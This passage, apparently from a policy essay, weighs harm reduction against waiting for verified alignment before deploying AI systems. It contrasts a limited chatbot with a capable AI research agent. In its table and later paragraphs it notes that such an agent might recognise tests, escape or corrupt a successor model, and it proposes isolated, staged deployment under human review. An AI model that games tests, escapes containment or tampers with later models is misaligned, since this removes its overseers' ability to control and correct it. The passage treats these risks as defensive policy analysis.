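A clean syringe usually replaces a used one, so *r* is close to 1 for syringe exchange. It can be much lower for an AI company. If a rival will run a dangerous research agent regardless, the company's own agent adds a second source of risk without replacing the first, and the harm from the rival's agent does not count towards *r*. A company that says "someone else will do it" therefore has to show that its own deployment would replace someone else's.

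If containment removes 70 per cent of the harm per use and use grows by half, the left side is 1.5 × 0.3, or 0.45. Deployment then reduces harm if *r* is 0.8 but increases it if *r* is 0.2. In the second case, the developer could justify deployment only by the model's benefits, which is not a harm-reduction argument.

The formula uses averages, so it is a poor guide to irreversible failures. Van Lier and colleagues argue that a fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if people can contain and repair it, but that a catastrophe is not acceptable just because it is unlikely. Harm reduction also depends on whether someone outside the company can detect failures early enough to stop the programme. The table applies these conditions to two systems.

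| Condition | Chatbot with limited access | Highly capable agent doing AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back would mostly move the harm elsewhere | Often true, because customers can use another chatbot | Doubtful, because rivals' agents would run anyway |
| The safeguards work against this model | Engineers can check the few systems it can reach | Uncertain if it can write code and recognise tests |
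| People can repair the worst failure | Usually, by correcting answers and compensating customers | Perhaps not, if it escapes or corrupts a later model |
| Outsiders can detect failures in time | Users see the answers and can complain | Most failures would happen inside the company |
| People at risk have protection | Customers can complain or leave | The public has little say and no way to leave |

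Harm reduction is a better choice than waiting for verified alignment for a chatbot that answers questions about train times and refunds and can't run code or move money. If the chatbot has 100,000 conversations a day and gives a harmful answer in one of every 1,000, it will give about 100 harmful answers a day. The company can see within days whether a change has cut that to 50. Waiting would prevent few severe harms and would delay a useful service.

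Complaints will not reveal every problem, even with a simple chatbot. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* warns that rare failures can accumulate across a society and that AI systems may change the values by which people judge them. A regulator should therefore also survey users. It should reassess its approval if the company gives the chatbot more access, such as the ability to read a customer's email and issue refunds, even if the underlying model is the same.

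The research agent is a much harder case. On the evidence available in December 2026, a developer can't show that its safeguards would hold against a highly capable agent with bad goals, so it should not give the research agent broad access to the developer's code or let the agent help train its successor. The abstinence standard is the better choice for that use until there is much stronger evidence that the agent is aligned or can be contained.

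The developer could still allow a narrower use, such as letting a few copies propose experiments from an isolated system while people check each proposal and carry it out themselves. This would sacrifice much of the agent's speed but limit the damage it could do before someone noticed. The developer could then extend the agent's permissions in stages, as regulators can with a new aircraft, if people could recover from the worst failure at each stage. But human approval provides little protection if people can't check the agent's proposals.

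The case for abstinence is stronger for a government that can enforce a common limit than for a company acting alone. If only one developer holds back, others may take over some of its work, and *r* may be high. If a rule binds all developers and they obey it, nobody can step in, and *r* falls towards zero.
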